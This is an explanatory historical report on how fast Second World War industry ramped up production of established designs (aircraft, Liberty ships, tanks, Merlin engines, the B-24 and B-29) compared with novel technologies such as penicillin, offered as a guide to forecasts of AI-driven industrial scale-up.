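# How fast wartime industry scaled up new technologies compared with established designs

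## What a production ramp is and when its clock starts

During the Second World War the industrial powers multiplied their weapons output within a few years. The best-known case is the United States. *Industrial Mobilization*, Gropman's history of how the country organised its war production, reports that munitions output rose from virtually nothing in 1939 to a peak in late 1943 and early 1944. At that peak, the country made almost as much as all its allies and enemies combined. People often cite such figures as proof that industry can multiply production of almost anything if the need is great enough.

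Most of that output, though, consisted of things engineers already knew how to make: trucks, rifles, cargo ships and piston-engined aircraft. A smaller group went to the factories while scientists were still working out how to make them. It includes penicillin, microwave radar, jet engines, the German V-2 rocket, fluid catalytic cracking (a way of making petrol from heavy oil with a powdered catalyst) and the uranium and plutonium plants of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. How much longer did these take to reach large-scale output, and how much of the extra time went on invention rather than on putting up buildings and installing machines?

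Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, forecasts that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, use the wartime growth of tank, fighter and synthetic rubber production to estimate how quickly factories could produce robots. If the fastest wartime growth was in products that engineers already understood, it may be a poor guide to how fast factories could scale up production of machines that AI systems would still be designing while the factories tooled up.

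### From first unit to volume

A production ramp is the period in which output of a product rises from the first units to volume production. When a furniture firm launches a chair, the ramp runs from the first chair off the line to the months when the line is busy. Writers on manufacturing differ on when a ramp starts. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, start it when a new process enters a production plant and follow it as output grows from laboratory-sized batches to the quantities needed to meet market demand. Kim, Glock and Emde (2021), in *Production planning for a ramp-up process in a multi-stage production system*, start it at the end of product development and finish it at full capacity. These two starting points are close together for a chair but can be years apart for a wartime weapon, because armies ordered some weapons into production long before development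 had ended.

Full capacity is also a poor endpoint for a wartime ramp, because governments kept changing their orders and a factory might never reach it. Volume here therefore means the first month in which output reaches half of its wartime monthly peak. A toaster factory that peaks at 40,000 a month reaches volume in the first month it makes at least 20,000. Where no monthly figures survive, the date is based on quarterly or yearly figures and is less precise.

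This measure compares a product with its own best month, so a factory that never made more than ten a month "reaches volume" at five. If output was still climbing when the war ended, the peak is lower than it would have been in a longer war, which makes the volume date earlier. Both effects make late or troubled programmes look faster.

### Grades of novelty

A design is mature if engineers had proven its working principle and details before the order for mass production. For example, a bicycle maker might receive an order for 100,000 of a model it already sells. A product or process is a novel technology if nobody had used its principle in serial production when the order came, as with the ballpoint pen at the first factory to make it.

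GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, applies a similar test to single technologies. Its report on an American combat aircraft, *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition*, treats a technology as mature once engineers can readily fit it into a new product and count on it to meet the requirements. A machine can be unproven even when every part passes that test, because nobody has yet built that combination of parts. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and four grades are enough to sort the wartime cases.

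| Grade | What the makers already have | What they still have to do | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known design, known factory | Drawings, tools, trained workers | Add shifts, machines and materials | A kettle maker doubles output of its current kettle |
| Known design, new factory | Drawings and a working line to copy | Build the plant, install and test the tools, train workers | The same kettle from a second plant |
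| New model on known principles | Experience with the type | Finish the design, make new tools, find the faults | A larger kettle with a new body |
| New principle | A laboratory device, or only a theory | Find out how to make it in quantity at all | The first factory for microwave ovens |

A known design counts as mature whether the factory is old or new, and a technology counts as novel only if it relies on a new principle. New models based on known principles, including many wartime aircraft, fit neither category. Counting them as mature makes established designs look slower to scale up than they were and understates the gap between them and novel technologies.

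Building a new factory takes time even when there is nothing left to invent. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot plant would take 6 to 9 months to build in China at the fastest and two years or more in most Western countries, while refitting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Those figures are for the 2020s, and wartime builders worked under other conditions, but any ramp that needs a new plant has some minimum construction time. A technology based on a new principle usually needs a new plant, so novelty does not account for all of its delay.

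### Learning, freezing and changing

Output climbs gradually because a factory does not at first follow its written process exactly. Terwiesch and Xu call this written process the recipe. Skilled staff write it for small batches and precise equipment, but an ordinary workforce must then follow it in bulk, often on machines that cannot hold the same tolerances. Much of the early output is therefore scrap. The yield, the share good enough to sell, rises as workers follow the recipe more closely. Terwiesch and Xu call this learning and distinguish it from process change, in which engineers alter the recipe.

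Improving a production process raises what the plant could eventually achieve, but it makes part of what the workers have learned useless. In Terwiesch and Xu's mathematical model, a plant's knowledge grows with the effort put into learning and shrinks with every change, and it shrinks more where the steps of the process depend heavily on one another. The most profitable policy in the model can be to hold back changes, even free ones, if the plant starts with little knowledge, learning is hard, the product's life is short and demand climbs steeply. The chip maker Intel has followed such a policy, called "copy exactly", since about 1991. It equips its volume factories with the same machines as its development plant, even when suppliers sell newer ones.

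Those conditions are similar to those of a wartime order for a new weapon, but not the same. In the model, a recipe change lowers unit costs, so a firm that waits loses some money, whereas wartime engineers often wanted a change because the weapon did not yet work. The evidence for the policy is also narrow, since it rests largely on yield curves from one company's chip factories.

A design freeze is the decision to stop changing a design so that others can build tools and plants for it. A car maker, for example, fixes the shape of a door before ordering the presses that will stamp it. Eger, Eckert and Clarkson (2005), in *The Role of Design Freeze in Product Development*, interviewed managers and designers at eight engineering companies in Germany and three in Britain, and found that companies seldom freeze a whole design at once. Designers fix the parts with the longest lead times first.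 In one car interior that was the airbag. They had to settle it within a few months of starting work, and it then constrained the parts around it. A British maker of diesel engines also had an intermediate state, "chilled", for a part whose designer expected no more changes but had not yet handed over the drawings. A historian may therefore find several freeze dates for a single design.

An engineering change is an alteration to a design after production has begun, as when a kettle maker moves the switch after selling the first 10,000. Eger and colleagues repeat an industry rule of thumb that the cost of a change rises tenfold with each later phase. They did not measure this, but they do show one reason why late changes cause trouble. Designers at one firm made a metal pipe lighter without realising that it also carried a sensor's signal, and the sensor malfunctioned. Freezing a design early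 to avoid such changes may not save time. A study of the American electronics industry that they cite found no statistically significant correlation between freezes and development time. An early freeze can also lock in a mistake, and some of the research they review favours waiting when the requirements are uncertain.

Concurrency is the practice of building the plant or tools before engineers have finished developing the product. It can save months if the design holds, but if the design changes, the manufacturer may have to pay for the plant or tools twice. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, Glass (1988) names the atom bomb as a wartime example and tests the effects of concurrency in 14 American weapons programmes of the 1970s. Glass measured concurrency as the share of early operational testing that planners left until after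 they had authorised production. It explained only a couple of percentage points of the variation in schedule delay and about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. The four most concurrent programmes slipped by an average of 49 percent of their planned length, and the five least concurrent by 59 percent.

That is only weak evidence in favour of haste. Slippage against a programme's own plan does not show how long the same weapon would have taken if testing had come before production. All 14 weapons also reached the troops, so the sample excludes failures such as the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, which went into production well before testing was complete and which the Pentagon cancelled after buying 146.

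A pilot plant is a small working version of an industrial process that engineers run to learn how to build the full-size one. A dairy might make a new yoghurt in a 200-litre vat before it orders a 20,000-litre one. This step matters because, as Terwiesch and Xu point out, a chemist who wants 10 kilograms of a substance cannot simply multiply the instructions for 10 grams by a thousand. One reason is that a vessel ten times as wide and tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much wall to cool it through, so a reaction that stays mild in a flask can overheat in a tank.

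### Five dates

Five dates fix the history of a ramp:

1. First working device: somebody shows the thing working at all, on a bench or a test stand.
2. Decision to mass-produce: a government or firm commits money to making it in quantity.
3. First production unit: the production plant, as opposed to the workshop that built the prototypes, completes its first example.
4. Design freeze: the makers stop changing the design. Some programmes had several freezes and some had none.
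5. Volume: monthly output first reaches half of its wartime peak.

A new kettle might work on the bench in March, win approval in June, have final drawings in September, come off the line the next January and reach volume production in May. The ramp took 14 months counted from the working prototype, 11 from approval, 8 from final drawings or 4 from the first production unit. In wartime, stages could overlap so much that the decision to mass-produce came before the first working device, and the design freeze came after the first production unit.

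American mobilisation as a whole has the same problem. Officers planning it between the wars built their plans around "M-Day", the first day of mobilisation, which they assumed would coincide with a declaration of war. Gropman's history shows that mobilisation was under way well before the United States declared war. President Roosevelt was considering how to mobilise industry before Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, British and French orders reached American factories in 1939 and 1940, and the United States began shipping arms to its allies under the Lend-Lease programme in March 1941. The climb to peak output took about two years measured from Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but four measured from 1939.

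The customer's wait runs from the decision to make a product until it is produced in volume, while the ramp itself runs from the first production unit to volume. A new technology can have a long wait and a short ramp if most of its problems came before the plant had made anything.

### Doubling times and learning curves

Doubling time is the time output takes to double at a given rate of growth. If a factory makes Q1 units a month at one date and Q2 units a month at a later date, and t is the time between them, then

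T = t × ln 2 / ln(Q2/Q1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a radio factory makes 200 sets in January and 1,600 in October. Output has grown eightfold in nine months, so T = 9 × 0.693 / 2.079, or 3 months. That is three doublings, as one can check by hand: 400, 800, 1,600.

If the factory had also finished 5 sets by hand the previous November, and the count started there, output would have grown 320-fold in 11 months and the doubling time would drop to 1.3 months, although the factory is the same. A very small starting figure makes growth look much faster. Denain and Rivière give this warning about humanoid robots, whose output (about 16,000 in 2025) has been doubling every 6 months, while output of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, takes some 8 years to double. Their wartime growth rates can also be converted to doubling times. American fighter output that multiplied by 2.8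 a year was doubling about every 8 months.

A learning curve describes the fall in labour or cost per unit as the number of units ever made rises. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer trace it to Theodore Wright, who conjectured in 1936 that the cost of a given model of aeroplane in a given plant falls as a power of the cumulative number built. For the nth unit the usual form is

c(n) = c(1) × n^(-b)

where c(1) is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage fall each time cumulative output doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(-b). Take a learning rate of 20 percent, purely as an illustration since measured rates vary, which makes b about 0.322. If the first glider takes 1,000 hours of labour, the second takes 800, the fourth 640, the eighth 512 and the hundredth about 227. By then a workforce of unchanged size builds gliders more than four times as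 fast as at the start. A tenfold gain would need nearly 1,300 gliders, so a factory that has to multiply its output a hundredfold needs more people and machines as well.

Wright's conjecture covers one model in one plant. Workers can move part of the way back up the curve when production starts at a second plant or when an engineering change alters how they do the work. The formula also starts at the first unit, so it leaves out the months or years before anyone could build one.

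## Aircraft, ships and vehicles: ramps of established designs

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military planes. That was about as many aircraft as the country had built since the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history of the American army's air arm. Factories delivered 2,141 military planes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. The yearly figures below are from the history's chapter *The Production Record*. The doubling times apply the formula given earlier to each pair of years.

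| Year | US military aircraft | Multiple of previous year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | about 6 years |

Planes also became heavier, so these counts understate the growth. Between 1940 and 1944 the number of planes rose 16-fold and the total weight of airframes (aircraft without their engines) rose 45-fold. The main contractors' workforce grew from fewer than 80,000 people in January 1940 to more than 1.3 million in December 1943. Their floor space grew from 13 million to 175 million square feet over the same period, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history.

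*Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Air Forces statistics, lists monthly acceptances, the planes that the armed services took over from the factories. They peaked at 9,086 in March 1944 and first passed half of that in November 1942, 30 months after Roosevelt's call in May 1940. Training planes reached volume production in October 1941, after 17 months, and heavy bombers only in July 1943, after 38. Counting from May 1940 makes all three ramps look faster than they were, because British and French orders were already paying for larger factories. The official history estimates that this money brought the American peak forward by as much as a year.

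### The low starting point

The United States built 35 tanks between 1918 and 1933, each a different model. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) cites such low starting points to argue that there was no production "miracle". Total industrial output rose 25 percent from 1941 to 1945, compared with 53 percent in peacetime from 1921 to 1925. From 1941 to the wartime peak in 1944, it rose 45 percent, compared with 38 percent from 1921 to 1924.

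The United States made so many weapons by converting civilian factories and paying for new ones. War spending rose from less than 2 percent of national output in 1939 to 40 percent in 1944, and unemployment fell from 8.1 million people in 1940 to 670,000. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, adds that the country had plentiful raw materials and two oceans that kept enemy bombers away from its plants.

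The comparison with the 1920s only partly undercuts the wartime record, because 1921 was itself a slump, so peacetime growth also started from a low base, whereas by 1941 the rearmament boom had already begun. Even if industry as a whole grew at an ordinary pace, output of particular weapons still multiplied. The argument does explain that the growth came from moving idle workers and car factories into war production. This could happen only once, so a country that had already done it would have had to grow more slowly.

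### Filling the new factories

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised by the government since June 1940 had yet produced a plane. Production in the first year of the war relied on older plants with new extensions. A new assembly plant took 31 months on average from the start of work to full operation, including 18 months before its first acceptable plane. Extending a running plant took about 21 months. Switching a running plant to another type of plane took 28 months, although it usually kept making the old type for part of that time. The 31-, 21- and 28-month figures run to full operation, which comes later than volume as defined here.

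Factory buildings were usually ready before the tools, materials or workers needed to run them at capacity. In December 1942 General Arnold, commander of the Air Forces, told his staff that the new plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were working at 20 percent of capacity or less. Machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts, were the main shortage until the end of 1942. The Omaha plant was supposed to have all of its tools by the start of 1942 but had half. Aluminium then ran short until the summer of 1943, and after that manufacturers worried most about skilled labour.

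In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the government's Aircraft Production Board, blamed late deliveries mainly on poor management, while the Air Forces blamed a lack of materials. Both had an interest in the explanation they gave. But the five largest airframe companies had grown from an average of 3,500 employees each to more than 100,000 in five years, so their managers probably did struggle.

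### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a slow cargo steamer that the US Maritime Commission, the agency responsible for merchant shipbuilding, adapted from a British design. Roosevelt announced a programme of 200 such ships in January 1941. A yard in Baltimore laid the keel of the first, the *Patrick Henry*, in April and delivered it at the end of December.

Bokel and Clark, in *Acquisition in World War II*, describe a ship design that gave up performance so that it could be built faster. It used an old-fashioned engine because suppliers could make enough of them. Shipyards welded much of the hull, which saved time and steel, and the Commission bought materials centrally. Yards also learned to weld large sections away from the slipway and lift them into place by crane. The *Patrick Henry* took eight months from keel to delivery, and by 1943 the average ship took about six weeks.

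Bokel and Clark put output at about 271 ships in 1942, which looks too low given that American yards completed some 2,700 Liberty ships in all. Their statement that output doubled in 1943 is more plausible. If deliveries climbed fairly steadily over the two years, they passed half their peak in the second half of 1942, 18 to 23 months after the order.

The Commission in effect froze the design when it placed the order. Most later changes dealt with faults, and the worst came from the new building method, welding. Some early welded hulls cracked and a few broke in two, a problem the riveted original did not have, so yards had to strengthen details such as the corners of the hatches.

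### Packard's Merlin engines

The Merlin, a Rolls-Royce aero engine, first ran in 1933 and powered the Spitfire and Hurricane fighters. Britain offered it for manufacture in the United States in June 1940. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was directing defence production for the government, first asked Ford to build it. Henry Ford refused to make engines for the British, so Knudsen turned to the Packard car company, which signed a contract in September. Packard refitted an unused plant in Detroit and ran its first engines on the test stand in August 1941. By the end of the war the American services had accepted 54,714 engines from Packard.

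Packard produced its first engine eleven months after the contract. That was quick, but it could use an existing building and was making an engine that thousands of pilots were already flying. It still had to redraw the British plans to American drafting conventions and obtain special machinery, and a shortage of machine tools sometimes put it behind schedule. Aircraft-engine plants in general took 23 months to reach full production. Converting a car-engine factory took about as long as building a new one, because making the special machinery took about as long as constructing the plant.

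By that average Packard would have been in full operation around August 1942. Its output peaked later because orders kept growing. In 1944 the Air Forces were still paying for two more plants to relieve a shortage of Merlins. Packard may therefore not have reached half its peak output until 1943. Rolls-Royce also kept developing the engine, so Packard never had a final design.

### Converting the car industry

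Car companies could not simply switch their assembly lines to aircraft. In October 1940 the Army Air Corps judged that most car factories lacked the floor space and headroom to assemble planes. Whether their machinery could make aircraft parts was disputed. In December Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers proposed that the industry use its idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day while still making cars. The companies replied that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools would suit war work, while the machine-tool makers and the unions estimated 50 percent. By June 1942 the industry had converted 66 percent of its machine tools.

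Reuther was therefore closer to the truth about the tools than the companies were, but his plan had other weaknesses. The Air Corps needed bombers more than fighters, and building 500 identical planes a day would have meant freezing a 1940 design that combat soon made obsolete.

Much of the delay in conversion was commercial. No company would give up its car lines unless its competitors did the same, so the government paid for new plants instead. In May 1941 it ordered a 20 percent cut in car production from that August. Because it would calculate the cut from the previous twelve months' output, manufacturers built cars at a record rate that summer. Conversion began in earnest only after Pearl Harbor, and the government stopped passenger car production after 31 January 1942. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, names the government's lack of authority over the companies as a main obstacle,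 along with missing plant and tooling and constant changes to military designs.

Car factories needed little or no conversion to make military vehicles, including trucks, and their parts. These products made up more than 70 percent of the industry's military output in 1940.

Tanks were harder, and Wanek notes that the United States was both developing them quickly and making them at scale for the first time. Chrysler agreed in August 1940 to build and run a tank plant in Detroit and completed its first tank in April 1941. The United States made 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943. It reached volume production during 1942, between 17 and 28 months after Chrysler's contract. Because the plant was new, Chrysler contributed managers and engineers more than existing buildings.

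### Ford and the B-24 at Willow Run

The Consolidated company of San Diego designed the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber, in 1938 and first flew it in December 1939. Early in 1941 the government brought in Ford to make it at Willow Run, a new plant near Detroit. Ford was originally supposed to supply only kits of parts for other companies to assemble. Later that year the government enlarged the plan to 200 complete planes and 150 kits a month.

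Ford had a proven aircraft to copy, but drawings existed for about 80 percent of it, and many of them contradicted one another. Consolidated's experienced mechanics had filled the gaps from memory, which Ford's new workers could not do. Ford replaced about 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that its workforce could follow. It also had to give up some car-making habits. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) describes Consolidated's engineers warning Ford that it could not drill oversized holes in aluminium parts to allow for adjustment by hand, as it did with car fenders.

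The first Willow Run bomber flew on 15 May 1942, according to Business Insider, although Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant* dates the first completed plane to 1 October. The Air Forces accepted only 24 planes from the plant that year. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943, and Ford's managers told him that design changes were to blame for the slow output. Consolidated's own plant in San Diego delivered 1,123 B-24s in 1942, which suggests that design changes were not the main problem.

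Output then rose quickly. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by the museum that holds the company's records, lists 37 planes for January 1943, 70 for February, 96 for March and 146 for April. These figures probably include kits. The Air Forces accepted 1,291 complete planes in 1943, so if the museum had counted only complete planes, the average from May onwards would have been about 118 a month, below the April figure. As late as September 1943 the Air Forces' procurement staff suggested that the government take over the factory, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*.

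In 1944 Willow Run delivered 3,991 bombers, by weight more than half the output of all Germany's aircraft factories that year. Its best month was 428 planes, which History of War dates to August 1944 and MiGFlug's *When America Built a Bomber Every Hour* to April. The plant probably reached half that rate, 214 a month, around the end of 1943, nearly three years after the decision. According to The Henry Ford, Ford had been planning for 650 planes a month when the government cut its orders. If 650 had been the peak, the plant would have reached half of it some months later.

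### Modification centres

The B-24s from Ford's line seldom matched exactly what squadrons wanted. Planes bound for the Pacific, for the desert or for hunting submarines needed different equipment, and crews in combat kept asking for more guns, armour and fuel. Aircraft companies wanted the government to freeze designs, but the Air Forces could not leave a combat plane's design unchanged for long.

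As a compromise, factories built one standard model in long runs and left most changes until afterwards. A finished plane flew from the factory to a modification centre, where mechanics fitted new radios, guns or fuel tanks. Engineers changed the factory model only when the gain justified interrupting production. The first centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. Twelve were working by July, most run by airlines because the manufacturers were too busy. At their peak, the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

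This kept the lines moving but required a lot of extra labour. Mechanics had to take apart what factory workers had just put together, and in one case they spent 8,000 hours altering a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build. By the summer of 1944 the Air Forces had enough aircraft to risk some delay and began moving changes back into the factories.

Air Forces statistics count a plane when it leaves the factory, before any modification, so monthly acceptances show when factories reached volume production. Combat-ready planes reached similar numbers somewhat later.

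### The B-29

Boeing began designing the B-29 Superfortress in June 1940. Like the B-24, it was a metal bomber with four piston engines, but it was far larger and had pressurised cabins and remotely controlled guns. On this report's scale, it was a new model on known principles. The army ordered 250 in May 1941, sixteen months before the first flight in September 1942, according to MiGFlug.

The new bomber's first production plane came in July 1943 and its 500th a year later. The B-24, counting all its factories, also took 12 months to reach its 500th. The new bomber took longer largely because of the time before production, with 26 months from order to first production plane, compared with about 15 for the B-24 at Willow Run. It reached volume production in December 1944, 43 months after the order, when monthly output was 190, just over half of the July 1945 peak of 375. Output was still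 rising until the last weeks of the war, so even this date may be early.

Flight tests of the airframe led to 900 design changes before large-scale production began. The engine, Wright's R-3350, gave more dangerous trouble, because an airframe fault usually meant rebuilding a section, while a failing engine could destroy the whole plane. The engine had first run in 1937 but still tended to overheat and catch fire. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype and killed Boeing's chief test pilot and his crew. Chrysler, which built the engine under licence in a vast new plant in Chicago, had to incorporate more than 6,000 changes during the war. The airframe and engine counts cover different periods, so they do not show which part needed more work.

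Factories shipped B-29s before engineers had fixed all of these faults. A modification centre in Birmingham, Alabama, with 8,000 to 9,000 workers, used most of its capacity on the planes, and the official history concludes that the B-29 was in effect service-tested in combat. Late machine tools, a more ordinary cause of delay, helped to hold back Bell's new plant at Marietta, Georgia, which delivered only four B-29s in 1943.

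### From order to volume

| Programme | First working example | Order | First production unit | Design freeze | Volume | Months from order to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ship | British cargo steamer already in existence | January 1941 | December 1941 | In effect, at the order | Second half of 1942 | 18–23 |
| Tanks | Earlier tank models | August 1940 | April 1941 | None lasting | During 1942 | 17–28 |
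| Packard Merlin | 1933 | September 1940 | August 1941 | None | Between August 1942 and late 1943 | 23–39 |
| B-24 at Willow Run | December 1939 | Early 1941 | May 1942 | Standard model, altered in batches | Around the end of 1943 | About 33 |
| B-29 | September 1942 | May 1941 | July 1943 | None before production | December 1944 | 43 |

The dates for Liberty ships, tanks and the Merlin are estimates from yearly figures or from averages for similar plants. The order dates for tanks and the Merlin are for a single leading manufacturer. With those allowances, the established designs took about one and a half to three years to go from order to volume production, nearly always in a new or refitted plant. The B-29 took a little over three and a half years.

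## Penicillin: from laboratory flasks to deep fermentation tanks

Some moulds produce penicillin, a drug that kills many of the bacteria that infect wounds. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, discovered it in 1928, when a stray mould killed the bacteria around it on a laboratory dish. He could not purify it or produce much of it, and for a decade it was little more than a laboratory tool.

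In 1939 Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford University set out to turn penicillin into a medicine. In May 1940 they found that it protected infected mice. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes the first patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander, whom the team treated in February 1941. He improved within days, but the team ran out of the drug and he died. They had shown that penicillin worked, but nobody knew how to make it in bulk.

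### Mould on a surface

The mould needs air, so the Oxford team grew it as a mat floating on a shallow layer of nutrient broth, a method called surface culture. According to Short's *Antibacterial Warfare* (2021), they used baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and later 400 stackable ceramic vessels designed by the biochemist Norman Heatley. Workers seeded each vessel with mould, waited about ten days and drew off the broth, into which the mould had released penicillin.

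The broth contained very little penicillin. According to Costello's *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (1966), a million units at first required about 210 litres of broth. A unit is a standard measure of the drug's strength, and a million units is about 0.6 grams of pure penicillin, roughly what doctors in 1944 gave one patient with severe blood poisoning. Oxford's trials needed up to 500 litres of broth a week, which at that yield contained enough penicillin for two or three such patients.

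In a surface plant, the mould grows only on top of the broth, so ten times the output takes about ten times the bottles and ten times the workers to seed, check and empty them. British chemical firms were busy with other war work, so in the summer of 1941 Florey and Heatley went to the United States to look for manufacturers.

### Better broth and better moulds

They reached the Department of Agriculture's Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on 14 July 1941. Work began the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*. The laboratory already had experience with moulds and was looking for uses for corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch from maize.

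Within a few weeks Andrew Moyer, one of the laboratory's scientists, raised the yield by replacing the sucrose in Oxford's broth with lactose. He then added corn steep liquor, which raised it tenfold. The laboratory later raised it further by adding phenylacetic acid and similar substances from which the mould could build penicillin.

Robert Coghill, who headed the laboratory's fermentation work, suggested at his first meeting with Florey that they grow the mould submerged in the broth instead of on its surface. But Oxford's mould made only traces of penicillin when submerged, so Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria tested other strains. Only one other strain of the 1,000 in the department's collection made penicillin, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Raper's group eventually found a strain that gave acceptable yields when submerged, and people sent soil samples from around the world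 in the hope of a better one.

The best strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market and produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Scientists at the Carnegie Institution exposed it to X-rays and obtained a more productive mutant, which a group at the University of Wisconsin improved with ultraviolet light. The sixfold difference between the two moulds and the tenfold difference between the two broths cannot simply be multiplied together, because the tests may have used different conditions.

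The Peoria results helped persuade the drug companies to work on penicillin. In December 1941, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the heads of Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle met the Committee on Medical Research, the federal body that sponsored wartime medical work. After hearing about corn steep liquor, George Merck said if his laboratories could confirm the results, industry could make the kilogram of penicillin that Florey wanted. The four firms agreed to assign research staff to producing it.

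Output stayed tiny for another year. Merck's pilot plant grew a few hundred litres of culture a week in flasks and trays. It supplied penicillin for a patient in New Haven in March 1942 and for ten more by June. Short writes that the country had enough for about 100 patients at the end of 1942.

### Submerging the mould

In deep fermentation, the mould grows throughout a tank of broth while machinery stirs the broth and blows air through it. Output depends on the tank's volume rather than its surface area, so one large vessel can replace thousands of bottles. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes how American companies were already growing other moulds in large vats to make citric and gluconic acid, but penicillin was much harder to make this way.

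The first difficulty was giving the mould a constant supply of air, because air bubbling through corn steep liquor made the tank foam badly. Squibb solved this with a chemical that suppressed the foam. The stirring also had to be thorough but gentle, because the mould grows as a web of fine branches and stops making penicillin if they break. Engineers had to design new mixing gear, and also new cooling systems, since the mould needed a steady 24°C and a large tank is hard to cool.

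Bacteria were a worse threat. They grow as well as the mould does in sugary broth, and a few that got in could destroy all the penicillin within three hours, according to *Science*, a June 1944 report in Time. The air had to stay sterile throughout a run of several days. A stray germ could spoil thousands of gallons in a deep plant, compared with one bottle in a surface plant.

Even an uncontaminated tank produced broth with little penicillin in it. *Time* put the concentration at 0.002 to 0.006 percent, or 20 to 60 grams per tonne. Heat destroyed the drug, and manufacturers could lose up to two-thirds of it during purification. They learned to extract it at low temperatures and then freeze-dry it under vacuum, which left a stable powder.

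### Pfizer's ice factory

Pfizer, then a supplier of food chemicals, knew more than most firms about growing moulds in tanks. It had begun making citric acid from a mould after the First World War disrupted imports of Italian lemons. Jasper Kane, its research director, had helped move that process from shallow pans into deep tanks by bubbling air through the liquid while an electric stirrer turned it.

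Even so, Pfizer first tried to make penicillin by surface culture. Flavell-While recounts in *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers* that contamination forced the company to throw away whole batches. Kane then proposed deep tanks. John Smith, the factory manager, called the mould "as temperamental as an opera singer" and pointed out that the firm would lose much more with a spoiled tank than with a spoiled flask. Equipment was scarce, so Pfizer would also have to take tanks away from profitable products such as citric acid. A rival might also find a cheaper method in the meantime.

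The board agreed despite these objections. Pfizer bought a disused ice factory in Brooklyn, and the engineer John McKeen fitted it out with second-hand boilers and other salvaged equipment. His staff worked 16-hour days and finished in four months instead of the planned six. The plant had 14 tanks of 7,500 gallons each. A surface plant would have needed about 400,000 one-litre flasks to hold as much broth.

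Pfizer's plant must have opened on 1 March 1944, the date given by the American Chemical Society, rather than on 1 March 1943, as Flavell-While has it. Even at the poor early yield of one million units per 210 litres, a single filling of the plant's tanks would have produced about 1.9 billion units, more than four times what the whole country made in June 1943. Flavell-While also says that Pfizer bought the building in early 1943 and took four months to convert it, which conflicts with the earlier date.

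Pfizer's conversion took four months, whereas an average new aircraft plant took 31 months to reach full operation. The conversion went quickly partly because Pfizer had a building, tanks and people who had run a similar process for years. Deep fermentation of penicillin was new, but it was a smaller change for Pfizer than for most other firms.

### Two kinds of plant at once

In early 1943 army doctors tried penicillin on soldiers with infected fractures at a hospital in Utah, and the results convinced the army that it needed the drug. Later that year the War Production Board, which controlled industrial materials in the United States, took charge of production. It considered more than 175 companies, chose 21, and gave them priority for building materials and supplies. That September, BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943) reported that the country could still treat only a few hundred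 cases a week.

The Board allowed more than one method. Pfizer built tanks, while Lederle, and apparently Parke-Davis, began production with surface culture. Costello says Merck used surface culture too, but MIT Technology Review's *Medicine's Manhattan Project* (1999) shows tanks at Merck's New Jersey factory, so Merck probably switched to them.

Timing most likely explains the Board's choice. It picked its companies before anyone had run a full-size penicillin tank. A surface plant needed a lot of labour, but its output was fairly predictable, because a thousand bottles work in the same way as one. A tank plant could produce far more, but it could also lose batch after batch. The Board wanted a stock of the drug ready for the invasion of France, and waiting to learn which method was better would have taken months. Building both was a form of concurrency that insured against one method failing.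 Several companies were also trying to make penicillin by chemical synthesis, which would have made both kinds of plant obsolete, but they did not succeed.

The insurance was fairly cheap. By June 1944 the 21 manufacturers had about $20 million of plant, roughly $1 million each. Firms that had chosen surface culture were at a disadvantage later. Lederle had left the penicillin market by 1947, and four other producers had left by 1950. Costello could confirm the method of only two of the five, and both had used surface culture.

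### Output and doubling time

| Year | US output (billion units) | Multiple of previous year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | | |
| 1944 | 1,633 or 1,663 | 78 or 79 | 1.9 months |
| 1945 | 6,800 to 7,052 | about 4 | about 6 months |

The American Chemical Society puts US penicillin production at 1.663 trillion units in 1944 and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. HistoryNet gives 1.633 trillion and 7.052 trillion, without naming a source. All these totals most likely come from the War Production Board's records. The Federal Trade Commission's *Economic report on antibiotics manufacture* (1958) drew on those records and on returns from the companies.

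The two figures for 1944 differ by one digit, so one is probably a copying error. Either figure gives a doubling time of 1.9 months. For 1945, "more than 6.8 trillion" is consistent with 7,052 billion, and the gap of about 4 percent hardly affects the growth rate.

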